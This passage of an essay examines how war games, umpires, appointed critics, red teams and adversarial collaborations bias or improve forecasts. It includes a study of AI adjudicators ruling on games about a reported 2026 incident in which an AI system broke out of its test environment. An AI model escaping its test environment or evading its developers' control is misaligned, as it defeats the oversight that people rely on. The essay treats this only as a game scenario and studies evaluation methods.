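or about three in ten thousand. A losing player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Most war games take place only once, so one freak result can decide everything, and an umpire who corrects it may make the game more realistic.

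Such corrections steer the exercise if the umpire makes them in only one direction. Suppose a fleet has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack, and the umpire orders a second roll whenever it sinks but never when it survives. The fleet then survives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of the time. The umpire could defend each extra roll as correcting an unlikely result, and a reader would need a record of all the rulings to notice the pattern.

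Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the Akagi's air group and attended the games, wrote that Ugaki frequently set aside the umpires' rulings and that every operation in the games succeeded "without the slightest difficulty". Rubel thinks the planners' worst mistake was to ignore a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on Midway. The plan depended on surprise, and there was no time to write another, so the planners did not even extend their searches of the area where the Americans might be waiting.

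The Midway game illustrates how an umpire could protect a plan, but the evidence that Ugaki did so is weak. No records of the game survive, and no account other than Fuchida's confirms that Ugaki changed the result. Rubel also relies on Fuchida's book, in which historians have since found serious errors. One is its claim that Japanese aircraft were on deck, minutes from take-off, when the American dive-bombers arrived. According to Wargame Space's summary of the research, flight logs show that the carriers launched and landed patrol aircraft until about ten minutes before the attack, which would have left no time to prepare a strike on deck. Fuchida was also writing for readers who were critical of Japan's wartime leaders.

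### Millennium Challenge 2002

The American case is much better documented. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002* describes an experiment, ordered by Congress and held in July and August 2002, that was meant to assess new ideas about fighting wars quickly. It involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and combined real and simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing force. He attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated a simulated American naval group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

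The organisers restored the fleet and started again. In a 2015 account, the writer Micah Zenko reports that they then ordered Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that the American side, Blue, could destroy them, and not to shoot down aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Blue won, and according to Zenko, the command admitted in its final report that it had restricted Red until the outcome was scripted.

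Van Riper called the exercise rigged at the time. His classified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), became partly public only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it. The report suggests that the problem began before the simulated fighting, with an analysis plan that defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept under test and did not include rejection. Even if the concept had failed completely, the organisers could have revised it and called the experiment a success.

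Restarting the game was defensible because the thousands of troops taking part would have learned little if the exercise had ended with the first attack. But the restrictions on Red took away its freedom to choose how to fight, so Blue's later victory can't show that the concept works against an enemy who has that freedom.

The first result is also weaker evidence than its admirers tend to claim. The Washington Post reported that the defeat foreshadowed the difficulties American forces faced in Iraq from 2003, but it came from one run of one simulation. Rubel also notes that players take more risks than real commanders do. In Cold War games, Blue players often left ships carrying landing forces in exposed positions and lost them. Some of the best-known criticism of the exercise comes from Red's side. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) explains that Gary Anderson, who had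 been on the red team, uses the exercise to teach students how not to run a war game. Still, the command's admission makes the charge of steering far stronger here than at Midway.

### The adjudicator as the dominant player

In both stories, someone who was officially not a player influenced the result more than any player did. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that this is normal because adjudicators, whom organisers wrongly treat as impartial controllers, are the dominant players. Each ruling changes the situation in which the other players make their next moves. Downes-Martin therefore wants analysts to study the adjudicators' behaviour as closely as the players'.

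He thinks the usual methods are least reliable on novel problems, such as a regional nuclear war, for which there is little experience or data. When an umpire rules on a tank battle, other experts can compare the ruling with real battles. There are no records of a superintelligent AI trying to escape from its developer, so a ruling on that scenario depends almost entirely on what the umpire already believes.

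Organisers can limit the adjudicator's freedom by choosing a method in advance. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules, tables and dice decide every result, as in the early Kriegsspiel war games of the 1820s. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* explains that most board games work this way and so need no referee. In free adjudication, umpires decide from their own expertise. Many umpires had adopted this method by the 1870s because the rigid rules were too slow. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give an initial result, which the lead adjudicator can change.

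Rigid adjudication doesn't remove bias, because the people who write the tables can build their expectations into them. But they have to do so before they know which move will matter, while umpires in a free game already know how the game is going when they rule.

Free umpires may also have a fixed ending. Rubel describes games in which a certain situation has to arise by a certain point for the game to meet its sponsor's objectives. The umpires start from the end of the last turn and the players' new moves, then work out a plausible course of events that produces the situation they need. Scenario writers with a fixed ending do much the same, but in a game the players may believe their own decisions produced the result. Rubel considers such games useful for finding defects in a plan, but not for finding out who would win.

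### Different rulings on the same dice

Adjudicators are hard to compare in a live game because one changed ruling alters every later move. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) avoided this by having AI adjudicators rule again on 378 actions from nine recorded games, with the players' moves and the dice held fixed. The games were about the aftermath of the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment. Daniel Epstein founded the consultancy that designed the exercise.

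Each action came with the player's claimed chance of success, along with arguments for and against. Under the rulebook, the claimed odds set a difficulty from 1 to 20:

difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage)/5 + 1, rounded.

The arguments and the player's resources then raised or lowered the roll of a 20-sided die, and the action succeeded if the total reached the difficulty. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success, which set the difficulty at 9. The roll was 10, and the rulebook's modifiers raised it to 12, so the action succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled freely on the same action, it set the difficulty at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

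Epstein measured how closely each adjudicator followed the player's claimed odds. A correlation of −1 means that the difficulty falls exactly in step as the claimed odds rise, and 0 means that the claimed odds don't predict the difficulty. The other adjudicators in the table are Anthropic's Opus 5 and a panel of four models from different developers, whose middle estimate decided the ruling.

| Adjudicator | Correlation between claimed odds and difficulty | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Total successes out of 378 |
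|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook (rigid) | −1.00 | – | – | 271 |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | −0.93 | 13 | 5 | 279 |
| Opus, semi-rigid | −0.65 | 3 | 16 | 258 |
| Gemini, free | −0.31 | 12 | 32 | 251 |
| Opus, free | −0.41 | 28 | 19 | 280 |
| Panel of four | +0.09 | 24 | 16 | 279 |

The rulebook's perfect correlation was built in by design, and it shows how a rigid system can reward an advocate. Leaving other adjustments aside, a player who claims a 60 percent chance must roll 9 or more, and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the player claims 90 percent for the same action, the required roll falls to 3 or more, and the success rate rises to 90 percent. Someone assigned to make an ending plausible, or who came to believe in it while working on it, would succeed more often just by being more confident. Free adjudicators and the panel were less swayed by players' confidence, although the study doesn't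 show whether their odds were more accurate.

The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, more than one in ten, but the success rate rose only from 72 to 74 percent because 24 reversals turned failures into successes and 16 did the opposite. An organiser who checked the adjudicator only by its success rate would miss most of these changes.

Much of this was inconsistency rather than disagreement with the rules. When the same model ruled on the same actions twice, it changed 3 to 6 percent of results under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 percent under free adjudication, so the method clearly affected consistency. Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. Rulings on which the panel's members differed widely were no more likely to depart from the rulebook than the others, so the panel's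 disagreement could not be used to identify fragile rulings.

The study doesn't measure steering, because none of these adjudicators had an assigned conclusion, but it does show how few rulings an adjudicator would have to change to alter a finding. One of the exercise's published findings was that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. This finding depended on only 15 rulings and held in six of nine games under the rulebook. Changing one failure to a success in each of the other three games would have produced it in all nine, while raising the overall success rate by less than one percentage point. The panel's rulings did produce it in all nine. By contrast, a finding that depended on 190 rulings held in all nine games under every adjudicator, except in one game of one repeat run.

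Epstein therefore recommends that organisers publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion. Readers can then see which results a few favourable rulings could have produced, though not whether any ruling was right.

### Could the game have ended differently?

Epstein also proposes that organisers show, before the first run, that the exercise could reach the other outcome. The proposal addresses tests that steer an AI system towards some behaviour and then report that the system chose it. It is one line in a table of suggestions, and nobody has tested it, but it would suit any exercise where readers might mistake an outcome the organiser chose for a finding.

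To check a game about whether two countries go to war, the organiser would write out a series of permitted moves and believable rulings that ends in peace. If no such series exists, the war was part of the premise, and the organiser should say so in the report. The restarted Millennium Challenge would probably have failed this check, because once Red had to expose its radars and let Blue's troops land, it is hard to see how it could still have stopped Blue from winning. Either side could plainly have won the first version, which may be the best argument for taking its result seriously.

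Passing the check proves little, however, because an ending that players could reach may still be very unlikely. If peace requires five favourable rulings in a row, each with a 20 percent chance, an organiser can truthfully say that the players could have reached it, although only about three games in ten thousand would. A stricter test would have a team try several times to reach the other ending and report how often it succeeded. Adjudicators would need to judge those attempts by the same standards as in the main game.

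### When AI players receive an objective

An organiser can steer a game without changing its rules or rulings by telling one side what to want. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, put AI models in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute.

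In the first set-up, the AI players chose their own aims and avoided war, though they made demonstrations with nuclear weapons. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, designed for battlefield use, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. Then the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

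The result surprised League and Dawson because earlier experiments had led them to expect escalation from the start. Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations, and League and Dawson report that he attributes this to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises calm down. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may be responsible instead.

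Three set-ups with a few runs each can't settle the cause. If the chance of nuclear war were 50 percent in every set-up, three runs in a row would still avoid it one time in eight. The contrast with Payne's result is harder to attribute to luck, because at his 95 percent rate of nuclear use, two runs would both avoid it only once in 400 attempts. But his games differed in at least two ways. His players had specified goals and chose moves from a menu, while the other players at first had no set goals and could write any move they liked. Either difference could matter, or the two could matter only in combination.

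The explanations may also be compatible. Being given an objective could bring out a tendency that a model learned from its training text but doesn't show when it sets its own aims. League and Dawson propose keeping the model and scenario fixed, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately, and running the game a few hundred times. This would show whether the objective matters for that model, but finding out whether the result is general would require testing other models.

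Red's objective of resolving the dispute "on its terms" also left little room for compromise. If Blue would never give way, Red could succeed only by force, and the researchers had come close to assigning the ending by setting that goal. An organiser could use the reachability check to find out beforehand whether any peaceful series of moves would satisfy Red's objective.

A NATO exercise used an opposite kind of instruction and produced the opposite behaviour. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters. The prompt penalised risky escalation. The AI kept up steady pressure but never made a direct nuclear threat, and experts on Russia found it more measured than the real Kremlin. Participants also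 noticed that it sometimes pressed on regardless of what NATO did, as though its moves had been decided in advance.

Keelin Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty and partly to training text, which she thinks makes models reasonable and inclined to consensus. Panda and Reddie use training text to explain escalation. Both could be right about different models or situations, but an explanation that covers both restraint and nuclear war is too general to predict what a model will do.

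A model's training text can also fix the ending of a game without any instruction. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running the game a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of the model's behaviour but would not show whether France was likely to invade. To detect the bias, the researchers would have to compare the model with something else, such as human players or a historical record it had not memorised.

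### What a fixed premise can teach

Many exercises openly fix part of the scenario in advance. In the "Day After" exercises that RAND developed in the 1990s, participants play senior advisers just after a disaster such as a nuclear attack. They respond, the crisis gets worse, and they respond again. In the last stage they return to the present and discuss what governments should do now to prevent the disaster or prepare for it. RAND first used the format for nuclear proliferation, then for cyberattacks, and more recently for crises involving advanced AI.

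Participants can learn something true from an unlikely premise. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency, which had expected federal help to arrive automatically, discovered that it had to request the help formally. This fact about American government would have been just as true if the disaster in the game had been almost impossible.

The exercise can't tell anyone how likely its premise is. Suppose 20 groups deal with a large cyberattack by an AI system, and 12 of them fail to agree on a response in time. If the players and rules are realistic, that suggests a 60 percent chance of failure once such an attack has happened. The chance that an attack and a failure both happen is

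P(attack and failure) = P(attack) × P(failure, given an attack).

This comes to 1.2 percent if the chance of an attack is 2 percent, and 12 percent if it is 20 percent. The 20 groups would have behaved the same way in either case, so a reader can't use their results to choose between the two figures. Participants may still leave with a higher estimate of the chance of an attack because of the explanation effect.

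Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which participants lead governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. The game assumes that transformative AI is possible but leaves the ending to the players and facilitators. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games over four years to describe recurring patterns, including destabilising races and strained international agreements. A government can use these patterns to see where an agreement might break and what it would need to prepare.

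Turning the frequency of an ending across the 43 games into a forecast would be a mistake, because the games share a premise and many rules, and an error in either would affect them all. The tabletop exercises based on AI 2027 have the same limitation. Rubel criticises a military organisation for giving a finding more weight each time it appeared in another game, even though the same senior experts tended to attend successive games and made similar comments at each.

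Repeated games are more informative when organisers deliberately vary the premise. Suppose a treaty to slow AI development survives in 12 of 20 games where each side can inspect the other's data centres, and in 5 of 20 where neither can. If the players, rules and adjudicators are otherwise comparable, the difference is evidence that inspections help the treaty survive in the game's world, though neither figure is a good estimate of a real treaty's chances.

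## Do appointed critics correct the problem?

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by alleging that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Church dropped the traditional post in 1983 but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa. Hitchens had already called her a fraud, so the Church was now hearing from a sincere critic instead of an appointed one.

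People who have invested in a plan tend to protect it, and someone whose job is to show how it fails can raise objections that colleagues would keep to themselves. This is the best argument for deliberately assigning a conclusion in a scenario exercise. But a critic can find a real flaw and still make the group's probability estimate worse. Suppose planners give a plan a 70 percent chance of working, and a red team finds a supply problem that would ruin one in ten of the cases where it would otherwise have worked. The true chance is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent, and it returns to 70 percent if the planners fix the problem. If they leave the meeting believing 40 percent, their estimate is less accurate than the one they started with.

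### Half a century of experiments

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis is the standard evidence in favour of devil's advocates. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969 of devil's advocacy and a rival method, dialectical inquiry. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also present a counter-plan. Experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. The experimental groups were mostly students and the field groups were practising managers, so the disagreement could be due to the participants as much as to the methods.

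In some of these experiments, participants predicted a quantity from several indicators, so the researchers could score their accuracy. This is closer to forecasting than counting objections would be, but predicting a figure in a task with a known answer is still very different from estimating the probability of a treaty in 2029.

### The same words from a sincere dissenter

Psychologists at Berkeley tested whether it matters if a critic is appointed or sincere. According to Spirituality & Health, participants in their first study sat behind partitions in groups of four and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured a low award. The researchers had scripted the other members' messages, and in some groups one of them argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the member's own opinion, while others read the same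 arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. All four used identical scripts. The group knew that one advocate privately agreed with the majority and that another believed the assigned position, but it didn't know the third one's opinion. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. Even the advocate known to believe the assigned position made no significant difference.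 One likely reason is that nobody can change the mind of a person who is playing a part, so there is less point in arguing seriously with them.

Readers of a scenario with an assigned ending need to know that it was assigned so they can allow for one-sided selection, but disclosing this may make the critique easier to dismiss.

The experiments isolate the effect of the label very well, but they don't capture the fact that real advocates write their own arguments, which could matter in practice. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue points they did not believe and produced superficial objections. The Berkeley results also concern how balanced people's thoughts were and how many ideas they had. There is no correct award for pain and suffering, so nobody can tell whether the participants with more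 balanced thoughts also judged more accurately.

### Real and contrived disagreement

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a German experiment that compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. It put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three already favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a bias towards seeking information that supported the group's favoured option, and differences in the groups' confidence helped to explain the result.

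Sincere dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member held different facts, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when every member initially favoured a wrong candidate.

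Appointed and sincere critics may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) examines groups that kept putting money into a losing option. Groups did this less when their members disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role makes it acceptable for a member who already has doubts to keep expressing them.

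AI systems can now act as the critic. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a similar hiring task. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group was agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without GPT-5 (33 percent) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (57 percent).

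The devil's advocate was only one of three kinds of help, so the whole gain can't be attributed to it. The groups with AI help were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more agreement rather than better judgement.

### Team B

An organiser who wants sincere dissent can recruit people who already disagree. The US government did so in 1976, after critics complained that its intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let three teams of outsiders reassess the official estimates from the same secret evidence. Two studied air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives and became known as Team B. The team acknowledged in its report that the organisers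 had picked members who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

Team B argued that the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders, like Americans, saw nuclear weapons mainly as a way to prevent war. It believed Soviet leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It also expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. Team B had no evidence of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that one might be in service anyway. Treating the lack of evidence as a sign that the system was hidden would make the threat impossible to disprove.

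Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, concluded decades later that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates had been wrong. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' own estimates since the mid-1970s had usually overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. On that question, Team B was pushing up estimates that were already too high.

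Defenders, including Pipes, reply that the team was assessing Soviet intentions, not the number of bombers. They say the agencies had attributed American ideas to Soviet planners and had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s. Warsaw Pact war plans made public after the Cold War also provided for heavy use of nuclear weapons. These are fair points about the agencies' reasoning, but planning for a nuclear war doesn't show that Soviet leaders expected to win one.

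Team B's members already held their conclusion when they started, so they did not drift towards it. Selecting people who held that view had much the same effect on the estimate as selecting facts to support it. The Senate's intelligence committee complained in 1978 that the team represented only one part of the range of opinion. A one-sided critic improves an estimate only if the estimate errs in the other direction, and the organisers could not know beforehand whether it did. Another team, picked for a milder view of the Soviet Union, would at least have shown readers how much the result depended on the choice of members.

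### What intelligence agencies know about their own methods

After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to counter bias. They include devil's advocacy, "what if" analysis and competing teams. The agencies have made little effort to find out whether the techniques work.

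*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that no agency contacted for the study routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few existing studies were old and had mixed results. In some, a devil's advocate made people more confident in the hypothesis they already preferred, much as happened at Berkeley.

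The three RAND researchers also read 63 intelligence reports, of which 18 showed some use of a structured technique. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. Considering more outcomes helps readers who have to prepare for surprises. However, analysts may choose these techniques when a question already has many plausible answers, so the techniques may not have caused the wider range. The researchers did not check whether the reports that used techniques were more often right.

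In one of the reports, written decades after the Soviet exercise, a Team A argued against a Team B about a foreign country's political future. Artner and colleagues wanted to know whether the two teams really disagreed or had just been assigned their sides. Nothing in the report explained this, so even a reader inside the government could not tell.

The analysis of competing hypotheses, the best-known technique, made no significant difference to the German psychologists' judgments and has done poorly in a direct test of accuracy. It scores each hypothesis only by the evidence against it. Suppose hypothesis A fits four facts very well and conflicts strongly with a fifth, for ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Hypothesis B barely relates to the evidence and has ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method ranks B as more likely because −1 is better than −2.

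In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British analysts an invented case with a calculable answer. The analysts had to judge the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in it. Those who were trained in the technique and used it were better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who worked without it.

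Adjusting the analysts' estimates mathematically afterwards did help. Mandel and colleagues changed each person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaged them across people, which cut the average error by 61 percent. A similar adjustment did not correct the foxes' errors in Tetlock's Canadian exercise. It may have worked in the British case because that case described all four tribes in equal detail and because averaging cancelled some individual errors. Neither condition holds for a single team that has spent a month on one ending.

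### The case for bringing back military red teams

Alexandra Gerber, a RAND researcher, served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team at US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. In its plans, the command assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The red team challenged both. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

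The warnings changed little at the time. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, recalls that planners accepted that the alternatives were possible but had no clear process for making contingency plans without an order, and did not have to show the alternatives to commanders. The Army opened a red-teaming school in 2004 and closed it in 2021 without naming a successor. Many commands kept the cells that play the enemy but gave up the teams that questioned their own side's reasoning. Gerber thinks war games can't replace those teams, because a plan can do well against a simulated enemy and still rest on a false belief about an ally.

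Gerber wants every review of a plan to check its assumptions and planners to record why they reject a red team's findings. That record would be useful even when the red team is wrong, since a later reader could see what the planners knew. But the two examples are weak evidence that red teams are accurate, because a former member chose them after the outcomes were known, and Gerber doesn't report how many of the team's other warnings did not come true. The team also argued that Afghan forces "might not be capable", which is a good reason to prepare an alternative but can't be scored as a forecast.

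Another of Gerber's proposals would separate the two jobs. Forecasters would track things like the strength of a partner's army, and planners would re-examine an assumption when the forecasters' estimates changed. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) similarly recommends using forecasts alongside red teams and scenarios.

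### Steelmen and the ideological Turing test

Writing a steelman requires sympathy for a position rather than the hostility expected of a red team, and it risks producing a case that nobody holds. For example, an economist who steelmans a proposal to pause AI development might base it on unemployment, because economists find that argument respectable, even though the proposal's supporters mostly worry about losing control of the technology. The argument may be stronger by the economist's standards and still misrepresent the supporters.

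The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a check for this in 2011, the ideological Turing test. It adapts Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. Someone answers questions as though they held an opposing view, and people who do hold it try to tell the impostor from the genuine believers. The impostor passes if the judges do no better than chance.

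A writer can pass Caplan's test with a commonplace argument if believers actually use it, while a steelman can be excellent even if any believer would recognise it as an outsider's work. The test is useful to a scenario team before it writes a steelman. If sceptics of Plan A could describe its success so that supporters could not tell the description from their own, readers would know that the sceptics had at least understood the plan they rejected. Readers would not learn whether the plan would work, because people can accurately describe a false theory.

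### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the whole practice in his 2008 essay *Against Devil's Advocacy*. He thinks people should use arguments to decide which side to take. Someone who starts with a side and then looks for arguments is practising how to make any conclusion sound good. In an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, he imagines a person who writes a conclusion at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with reasons. However clever the reasons are, they cannot make the conclusion any more likely to be true, because it was written before them. An hour as devil's advocate may also leave people satisfied that they have considered the other side when they were never likely to change their minds.

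The tournament debaters' beliefs did move, but towards their assigned side, which hardly helps the defence of devil's advocacy.

The best reply to Yudkowsky's objection is that, although an assigned conclusion is no evidence for itself, people can find useful facts while arguing for it. If a red team reports that a plan needs 40 transport aircraft and the air force has 25, the planners can count the aircraft. The shortage is real whether the critic was sincere, appointed or paid per objection. Motive matters much more for a claim that nobody can check, such as a judgement that Chinese leaders would probably break an agreement. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against long-range scenarios, where very little can be checked.

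### Considering the opposite

People can also try to act as their own critics. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this with students who supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read two studies with opposing results on whether executions deter murder. Students normally rated the study that supported their view as the better one and became more convinced of that view. Asking them to be fair and unbiased, like a judge, made no real difference. Others were asked to consider whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had pointed the other way. This "consider the opposite" instruction largely removed the bias.

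The instruction to consider the opposite works better than a general appeal to fairness, probably because it gives people something definite to do. Earlier sections described two similar instructions, to list reasons against an anchor and to explain a second outcome. Considering the opposite doesn't always work. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor and then considered the opposite lowered their ratings of a supplier's costs but not of its service.

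Its successes may also have a less flattering explanation. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two proposed mechanisms. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may become less certain and retreat to a middle answer. Either would help someone whose estimate was too extreme, but would harm a forecaster who rightly gave a catastrophe a 2 percent chance and then moved towards 50 percent.

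Asking people for more reasons against an outcome can make them surer of it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had people read about a historical event and list either two or ten ways it could have turned out differently. People asked for ten struggled to find them, and thought the actual outcome had been more inevitable than people asked for two did. As with the invented disease, the difficulty seems to have made the alternatives look less likely. An organiser who wants scenario writers to doubt their ending should therefore ask for two or three good reasons against it. If the organiser needs a longer list, somebody else should write it, so that the scenario writers can read the reasons without having to search for them.

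### What to take from a critic's report

An appointed critic is most useful when the brief allows the answer "this doesn't work". *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on AI tools that monitor the environment for dangerous microbes. Small groups of experts played well-resourced attackers deciding whether to acquire such a tool, and had to describe how it would help them. The groups found that the tool was not particularly useful for designing a biological weapon and would make their plans slower and more complicated. They thought an attacker would do better to corrupt the monitoring system's data and create false alarms that could hide a real attack.

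The groups knew from the start that a later session would cover how to fix the problems they found. Batalis and colleagues believe this made the groups more candid, though they had no workshop without such a session for comparison. Their belief seems plausible, since people who want a tool to succeed can report its weaknesses more comfortably if doing so leads to a fix.

Planners can use a critic's report as a list of things to check. It may identify an unwritten assumption, a failure that a cheap precaution would prevent, or an early sign that the plan is going wrong. For example, one intelligence report in the RAND sample described what might set off an unwelcome event and who might be involved, but deliberately left out how likely it was. If a red team includes a probability of failure in its report, the planners should get a second estimate from people who have seen the same findings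 but had no side to argue.

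## Do sincere opponents produce better estimates?

In an adversarial collaboration, each probability comes from someone who holds the view behind it. The opponents design a test or an exchange together and publish the outcome jointly. Each side may still overlook facts that count against it, but the other side has good reason to point them out. Nobody is assigned a conclusion, so an assignment can't cause drift, but people who have argued for a view in public for years may be as attached to it as any debater.

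### How opponents design a test together

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a protocol for joint research by two scholars who would otherwise critique each other's work. They may ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter. They agree on a first study, decide which results would change their minds at least a little, and explain how they would interpret a result that goes against them. The arbiter records all this so that nobody can later misremember it.

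Both sides accept in advance that the first study will not settle the matter, and each may propose another after seeing the results. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. If the opponents still disagree, each writes their own discussion of the results. The three psychologists called the method new, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already run a similar collaboration.

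Their own dispute was about the error in the Istanbul study, where an added detail made a story seem more probable. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Some estimated how many of 100 people like her were bank tellers, and others estimated how many were feminist bank tellers. The second number can't be higher than the first, but people tended to estimate it as higher.

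Daniel Kahneman thought this happened because Linda resembles a feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought some people had misread "and". In "we invited friends and colleagues", for example, "and" covers anyone who is either a friend or a colleague. Hertwig therefore expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "and are", while Kahneman expected it to remain. Barbara Mellers arbitrated.

| Experiment | Average estimate for bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
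|---|---|---|---|
| First, with one unrelated category to estimate as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman, with five other categories to rank and estimate | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman on the phrase "and are", but the error also appeared with "bank tellers who are feminists", where both men had expected it to disappear. Hertwig and Kahneman then each proposed a further experiment, and each got the result he had hoped for. When they published, they still disagreed about what the findings meant. Mellers and colleagues argue that such a project succeeds if it produces surprising results and new hypotheses to test, even without agreement.

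Twenty years after the original study, outside researchers Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error again with Linda, but not with a second character, James, and found no support for Hertwig's explanation. Their results favoured Kahneman on the wording.

Opponents rarely give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had completed a collaboration. About 34 percent said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. The true rate of change may be lower, because the survey left out everyone whose collaboration had broken down.

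### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

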